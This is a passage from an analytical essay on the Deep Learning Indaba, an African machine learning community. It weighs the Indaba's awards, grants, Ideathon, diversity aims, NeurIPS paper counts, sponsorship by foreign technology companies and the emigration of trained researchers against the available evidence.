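Each of these two winners received 70,000 Kenyan shillings (a little under $700) and a sponsored trip, Atemkeng's to Oxford and Adekanmbi's to a NeurIPS workshop. The Indaba had no budget for the awards, so partner organisations paid for them. Dieng and colleagues thought the NeurIPS trips had encouraged nominations, especially for the Maathai award, which received 17.

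The doctoral award had only three nominees, and two of them received a prize or an honourable mention. The committee worried that nominations came from too few countries, and later results suggest this is still a problem. In 2019, 2024 and 2025, every doctoral winner and runner-up came from a South African university, and all three winners came from Rhodes. South Africa's universities may produce more strong theses in these fields, but the pattern could also reflect who hears about the award and has a supervisor willing to nominate them.

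The organisers have added three awards since 2018, which the Deep Learning Indaba lists alongside the original two:

- **Alele-Williams Masters Award:** for master's theses. It began in 2019 as the Kambule Masters Award and had its present name, after the Nigerian mathematician Grace Alele-Williams, by 2023.
- **Umuntu Award:** for exceptional service to the African machine learning community. The trustees give it at their discretion, and it existed by 2020.
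- **Cheikh Anta Diop Award:** for research, teaching and community service by academics in the early or middle part of their careers. The organisers gave it in 2024, and it may have been new that year.

Cynthia Amol of Maseno University in Kenya won the master's award in 2025 for a system that detects political misinformation in text mixing Swahili and English. To build it, she created a dataset that other researchers can use.

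### The 2020 grants and the Ideathon

When the pandemic disrupted the Indaba's 2020 plans, the organisers first encouraged IndabaX teams to postpone their events or hold them online. They later decided to replace the year's usual activities, including the awards, with several experiments. One was a grant scheme for six-month research projects, described in *Recipients of the 2020 IndabaX-AI4D Innovation Grants* (2020), a post on the Indaba's website signed "kathleen".

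The scheme had £60,000, mainly from international development and research bodies, including Canada's International Development Research Centre. It received 109 proposals in a month. At least two reviewers assessed the technical merit and social implications of each one. The organisers shortlisted 30 and funded 11, considering each team's make-up, country and requested amount as well as the scores. If they spent the whole sum, the average grant was about £5,450, several times what an IndabaX could get.

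One team in Tanzania set out to build a dataset for diagnosing poultry diseases, and another in Senegal worked on recognising spoken commands in six local languages. The winners also received mentors. The money reached fewer people than the number of projects suggests because some researchers belonged to more than one team, including Jeremiah Fadugba, who was on three of the 11.

The Ideathon now does something similar on a smaller scale. Participants propose a machine learning project, work on it with a mentor and pitch it to judges for small grants or other prizes. Applications rose from 22 in 2023 to 54 in 2025, when four teams won. *Deep Learning Indaba Ideathon 2025* (Hall, 2025) calls that year's competition the fifth, but the impact report calls it the fourth, which fits a start at the Tunis meeting in 2022.

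An early Ideathon winner, Amathambo AI, became a company whose software draws up duty rosters for hospital doctors. By the time of the 2024 report, doctors in South African public hospitals were demonstrating it. Successes like this have led more applicants to enter with existing start-ups, which the Ideathon was never meant to support. Bhoopchand is not on the competition's 2025 or 2026 committee.

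## What the organisers aim for, and what the evidence shows

In the organisers' 2017 report, Mohamed named two aims for the Indaba. One was for more Africans to take part in AI and machine learning and contribute to their advance. The other was diversity in these fields, especially for women and black people.

### Owners and shapers of AI

Mohamed justified the first aim by arguing that AI methods came mostly from the developed world, while Africans only received them. He said that if Africans wanted to use AI on their own problems, they had to be "owners, shapers and contributors". He had used nearly the same words when he introduced the Indaba on its website in July 2017. The organisers concentrated on students because students would become the next researchers, supervisors and founders.

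The argument is strongest where technology from elsewhere works badly in Africa. In a 2025 paper highlighted in the Deep Learning Indaba's *Urunana* (2026), for example, Hussen and colleagues found that the AI language models of the time supported only 42 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages. In *An Indaba to Advance Data Talent*, Marivate describes seeing such failures repeatedly, and adds that Western technology companies have typically kept sales offices on the continent but done little research there.

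Commercial developers have little reason to fill such gaps. In Chad, which has 123 languages, Abdel-aziz Harane Abounounou has gathered more than 68,000 transcribed voice clips in dialects of the Sara family, according to the Indaba's 2026 award citations.

By 2023 the trustees had another reason to want African ownership. In that year's annual report, the Deep Learning Indaba pointed to practices that harm African workers in data enrichment, the work of labelling and cleaning data for AI systems. The tone has also changed. In *2026, the year we shine*, Marivate (2025) wrote that Africans were "no longer waiting for inclusion" and were setting agendas themselves.

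Mohamed argued for the second aim by citing software for predicting reoffending that was biased against black people, and algorithms that encoded biases against women. He thought more diverse teams were the first step towards avoiding such systems. That is plausible, though he offered no test of it.

The organisers have made progress on diversity at their own meeting, where women rose from about a quarter of attendees in 2017 to 45% in 2023. But they choose who attends, so the increase is better evidence about their selection than about African machine learning as a whole.

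### Bhoopchand's own reasons

Bhoopchand's main aim is the more practical one of connecting African researchers. He told DeepMind that they had been working in isolation, and that some didn't know of colleagues working on the same subject at a nearby institution. The large number of applications in 2017 convinced him that people needed to connect. In 2022 he told INFORMS that networking was "what Indaba is all about".

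He also believes that diversity improves outcomes at work, and that building AI for everyone requires a wide range of voices. At DeepMind he has helped with inclusion and hiring groups, and mentored students in the company's scholarship programme.

He told Inside Higher Ed that Africans need to deal with the West "as equals", in an interview quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *Africa's deep think in being an AI leader* (2024). He did not want the West to treat Africa as a charity case, a testing ground for its technology or a source of resources to extract.

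Bhoopchand's stated hopes for AI are mostly about medicine. He would like AI systems to help human experts understand and treat conditions such as depression. He didn't discuss risks from advanced AI in the DeepMind interview, which was about his career and working life.

In May 2025 Bhoopchand and six co-authors published "Africa leading the global effort for AI that works for all" in Nature Africa. Wikipedia's Deep Learning Indaba article lists Georgina Curto as first author and Marivate among the others. Curto later discussed the argument in an interview, summarised in United Nations University's *Africa Leading the Global Effort for AI that Works for All*. She argues that grassroots groups such as the Indaba offer a model for other countries, because they train local people and work on local problems like health and access to finance. She wants people to judge AI by human well-being as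 well as the usual technical measures, and international collaboration to run in both directions.

That last point is close to what Bhoopchand means by dealing as equals, but the interview is Curto's and he may not share every emphasis. He and Marivate were on the Indaba's executive board when the article came out. The article's argument comes partly from insiders, so it isn't an independent assessment of the Indaba.

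### Counting papers at NeurIPS

The organisers measured African participation by counting accepted papers at NIPS. They found no papers with an author at an African research institution in 2016 or in the previous ten years. The 2016 papers had more than 1,000 authors at American institutions and more than 150 from the United Kingdom.

Mohamed acknowledged this count's limits. The data might contain errors, and they covered only accepted papers, so they couldn't show how many Africans had submitted one. The organisers left out Africans at institutions abroad and did not look at other conferences.

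*NIPS Authors 2006* (2017), a post on Marivate's website, describes the dataset as giving the countries of "corresponding authors", but the phrase is probably loose. NIPS accepted 403 papers in 2015, according to the IEEE Signal Processing Society, and a paper usually has only one corresponding author, so it is hard to see how the next year's papers could have had over 1,000 from the United States alone. If the phrase is exact, the count might have missed Africans who were co-authors but not corresponding authors.

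Bhoopchand dates the count of zero to 2017, but the organisers' data stop at 2016, and they published the result before the 2017 conference that December. He was probably thinking of the year they announced it. His description is also slightly narrower, because he refers to African authors at African institutions, while the organisers counted anyone working at an African institution.

In 2018 the main NeurIPS programme included two papers written entirely at African institutions, which Mohamed and colleagues believed were the first. Ofir Marom and Benjamin Rosman, of the University of the Witwatersrand, wrote about how a reinforcement learning program can apply what it has learned to new tasks without further training. Arnu Pretorius, Elan Van Biljon, Steve Kroon and Herman Kamper, of Stellenbosch University, studied how to set a neural network's starting values so that signals pass cleanly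 through many layers despite added noise.

Two papers are a real change from zero, especially as the requirement that every author work in Africa is stricter than the original one. It's less clear how much the Indaba contributed. Mohamed and colleagues mention the papers straight after describing a joint retreat that the two universities' research groups held following the Stellenbosch meeting. But that year's NeurIPS submission deadline was in May, four months before the meeting, so neither event could have produced them. The 2017 meeting might have helped, but Rosman and Kamper were established researchers in the Indaba's leadership and might have produced the papers without it.

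Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2025 or 2026. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) analyses every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025, but its summary gives no African total and singles out no African institution. InstaDeep's *NeurIPS 2025* (2025) announces three accepted papers, including one chosen for a talk, as about 0.3% of submissions were. The company presents that talk as showing African expertise, so some work probably came from the continent that year, but one company's papers don't show a trend.

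Any new count would also have to allow for the conference's growth. Figures from RIKEN AIP (2025) add up to 5,290 accepted papers in 2025, about 13 times as many as in 2015. The count would need a rule for papers shared between institutions, too. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2025) uses a sensible one, splitting each paper equally among its authors' institutions. A paper with one African institution out of four would then count as a quarter of an African paper, whereas the organisers' 2017 rule would count it in full. However, the 2025 analysis doesn't isolate Africa, because it groups countries by income, and it may assign global organisations' papers to the wrong country.

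Two broader counts are more encouraging:

- *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025) counts papers by institution in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, for African languages. The University of Pretoria leads with 53, ahead of Carnegie Mellon University in the United States with 44 and Saarland University in Germany with 38.
- *Africa-Papers* (2026) identifies 42,530 preprints, or papers that researchers post online themselves, with both an African subject and an author at an African university. They come from all the sciences. Language processing is the largest computing category, with 1,066.

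The Pretoria figure is good evidence that Africans are shaping at least one field. The preprint total is harder to use, since it covers many years and has no 2017 baseline. It also excludes Africans' work on general problems. Judging by their titles, neither of the two 2018 NeurIPS papers would be counted.

### What participants and alumni report

Respondents to the survey after the Kigali meeting gave the Indaba 4.5 out of 5 for helping to shape their ideas about future study or careers. This shows that they found the week useful, but not that they later did anything different, and people who enjoyed it may have been more likely to respond.

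Some testimonials are more informative because they describe what attendees did next. One 2017 attendee had been stuck on a master's degree and felt alone in the work. By the following year, they had found the courage to finish, given about 20 talks and begun hiring machine learning staff, and they credited the Indaba with all of it. Devon Jarvis started learning machine learning as a volunteer at the 2017 meeting, and has since completed a doctorate and set up a computational neuroscience laboratory in South Africa. The organisers choose which stories to print, so these are weak evidence of what typically happens to attendees.

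The evidence from collaborations is stronger, because a project can sometimes be traced to a meeting. Jade Abbott met Laura Jane Martinus at the Indaba, and they started a weekly reading group on language processing. They then built a system for translating English into Setswana that, by the organisers' account, matched the best results of the time. They submitted their first paper to a workshop at NeurIPS 2018.

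Masakhane, a research network for African languages, also began as a workshop at the Indaba, according to the Indaba's 2025 report. AfriDSAI's *Our Impact* says the network has over 1,000 people. This isn't an outside estimate, because AfriDSAI is the institute of Marivate, who co-founded Masakhane. But the network also appears with 31 papers in *The Rise of AfricaNLP*, so it is probably the Indaba's best-documented result. The organisers also trace groups for computer vision, climate and health to their workshops.

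Some effects were small but concrete. The hall that hosted the 2018 meeting had no internet until Stellenbosch University installed it, and the University of the Witwatersrand agreed to double the capacity of its computer laboratories.

Much less is known about jobs and companies. Bhoopchand says that members have joined top technology firms and founded start-ups in Africa, but gives no numbers. Mohamed and colleagues recommended in March 2019 that the Indaba's impact be measured, but by May 2026 the organisers had still not done so systematically. They now plan to survey alumni straight after the meeting, then six and twelve months later. A year is a short time for measuring effects on careers, since a doctorate alone takes several years.

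### Schools in other regions

Organisers of three machine learning schools outside Africa have credited the Indaba, in statements that Mohamed and colleagues printed:

| School | First event | What its founders credit |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern European Machine Learning | Cluj, Romania, July 2018 | confirmation that the idea could work, and advice from Mohamed, Paquet and Gouws |
| South-East Asia Machine Learning School | Jakarta, planned for July 2019 | a blueprint for reaching their goals |
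| Khipu | Montevideo, planned for November 2019 | the inspiration to start something similar in Latin America |

The Indaba itself published these friendly statements, but the founders are in a good position to know what influenced them. The Eastern European case is the weakest of the three. Viorica Patraucean and Razvan Pascanu say their idea came from concern about emigration from Romania and the wider region, so the Indaba seems to have encouraged a plan they already had. Khipu's founders say they wanted to start a similar effort as soon as they learned of the first Indaba. The statements are good evidence that the format spread, but not of how well it works in Africa.

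### What might have happened anyway

Several similar African efforts preceded the Indaba. Data Science Africa began its annual workshops in 2013, according to MIT Technology Review's *The future of AI research is in Africa*. Mohamed's 2017 report also lists a South African pattern recognition conference in its 28th year, a summer school linked to the Square Kilometre Array telescope, and a data science workshop at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences (AIMS). AIMS had a master's programme in machine intelligence soon afterwards. Marivate recalls that Google announced an AI laboratory in Accra in the same period, and Microsoft set up engineering sites in Lagos and Nairobi.

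The whole field was also growing very fast, with submissions to NeurIPS rising almost twelvefold between 2015 and 2025. Applications to the Indaba rose about fourfold between 2017 and 2025, so they don't show that African interest grew faster than interest elsewhere. Mohamed pointed out that neither India nor Africa had any NIPS papers in 2006, but that India later averaged 20 authors a year. He meant this as proof that change was possible, but it also suggests that a country can make this change without an Indaba.

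By the organisers' count, the earlier African events had produced no NIPS papers, and some were small or open only to South Africans. The Indaba brought together people from across the continent, apparently on a larger scale than the earlier events had, so it probably sped up the formation of networks such as Masakhane. It is much harder to say whether it raised the number of strong papers.

The organisers could now use the lottery for paid tickets in Lagos to test whether attending helps people's research careers. The lottery picked winners by chance, so winners and losers should be similar at the start. If the winners published more or found better research posts a few years later, attendance would be a likely cause. The test would cover only people who could pay, and some losers will attend another year, but it would be far better evidence than a satisfaction survey.

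### Money from foreign technology companies

Outsiders seem to have published little criticism of the Indaba, and its own organisers have raised some of the main objections. In 2017, Mohamed worried that so much of the funding came from international organisations and so many of the speakers from technology companies abroad. DeepMind was the largest sponsor that year and employed two of the organisers, which fits poorly with the aim of African ownership.

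The companies provide more than money. In *Deep Learning Indaba 2018*, Microsoft engineer Tempest van Schaik reported with approval that Microsoft was a headline sponsor that year and that her colleague Danielle Belgrave sat on the advisory board. Google gave every participant that year three months' use of its specialised AI chips. Google Research (2026) lists itself and Google DeepMind as sponsors of the Lagos meeting, where Google researchers also led tutorials and workshops. Such help is valuable to students without computing power, but it may also tie their skills to one company's products.

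The organisers' best reply is that they have spread the risk. Ten of the 14 sponsors in 2017 were South African, and by 2025 every donor supplied less than 15% of the budget. However, the 2025 sponsor list appears to name Google and Google DeepMind separately. If the organisers also count them separately, the two together could exceed 15%. The Indaba also spends nearly all it raises each year, so losing even a medium-sized donor would strain its finances.

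The Indaba has hosted criticism of the industry that sponsors it. Rabothata (2026), a doctoral student who attended in Lagos, describes a keynote about how a few powerful organisations increasingly shape AI. She names the speaker as Melanie Mitchell, but Marivate names her as Margaret Mitchell on vima.co.za, and he is more likely to be right because he was a keynote speaker himself. Subtler influence from sponsors, such as on which careers students come to admire, would be harder to detect.

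### Talent leaving the continent

Mohamed feared that the same sponsors and speakers would make students think they had to leave Africa to have an important career. The organisers invited local employers to counter this, and he hoped that training enough people would eventually create a critical mass in Africa. He also recommended a large careers fair, but in 2018 the organisers decided to rely on sponsors' stands instead.

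Training alone may not be enough. The World Bank's *From the margins to the center* attributes emigration partly to the shortage of AI jobs in Africa. If that's right, the Indaba could add to emigration by making its participants more attractive to foreign employers. Bhoopchand counts jobs at top technology companies among the members' successes but doesn't say where those jobs are.

Leaving Africa doesn't always end a person's contribution, as Bhoopchand's work from London shows. Hellina Hailu Nigatu, who won the 2026 Maathai award, is at Trinity College Dublin, but she studies gender bias in machine translation for three Ethiopian languages and employed seven Ethiopian students as paid researchers. Paquet still works for Google DeepMind and is also AI director at AIMS South Africa, where he leads a project to train university lecturers. But these people are unusually committed, and to settle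 the question the organisers would need to know where ordinary participants live and work five or ten years later.

### Elite conferences and local needs

The organisers use NIPS (now NeurIPS) papers as their main measure, so they judge success by the standards of a conference abroad. The measure is also partly unfair, because visa problems have kept many African scientists away from big AI conferences in the United States and Canada. A paper can also succeed at NeurIPS without helping anyone in Africa soon. Both of the 2018 papers, for example, were on general technical problems.

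Machine learning researchers make their reputations at these conferences, but South African institutions rewarded journal articles instead and divided the credit when several institutions shared a paper. Mohamed argued that this kept good local work from being seen and discouraged collaboration.

The organisers have since put more effort into publishing at home. *The Missing Continent* (2024), by Albert Kahira, posted on the Indaba's website, describes how poster sessions led to a call for short papers at the 2023 meeting. The call drew more than 80 submissions, many from first-time authors. Kahira concludes that the continent was never missing and that "we were just looking in the wrong place". He has a point, but the organisers' own publications can't replace outside review as a test of quality. The 2025 papers do seem closer to local needs. Many are on African languages, and others are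 on farming, public health and wildlife.

Local subject matter doesn't guarantee usefulness either. In *The Tensions of Pursuing African Excellence in Innovation*, a guest post on the Indaba's blog, Victoria Chasi (2026) urges African developers to work out exactly what people already do and how a product would improve it. She warns that others will step in if they don't. Chasi, who founded the technology company ARCHV, thinks scarce resources can lead to inventive solutions, but she doesn't accept them as an excuse for lower aims or ethics.

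Chasi is also sceptical of loose talk about data sovereignty, the idea that Africans should control data about themselves. Some developers take a model whose licence forbids commercial use, add a few layers and release the result under more permissive terms. She warns that the original developers could take action against them for breach of licence. Her objection seriously challenges the Indaba's idea of ownership, because people who build on someone else's model own only part of what they make.
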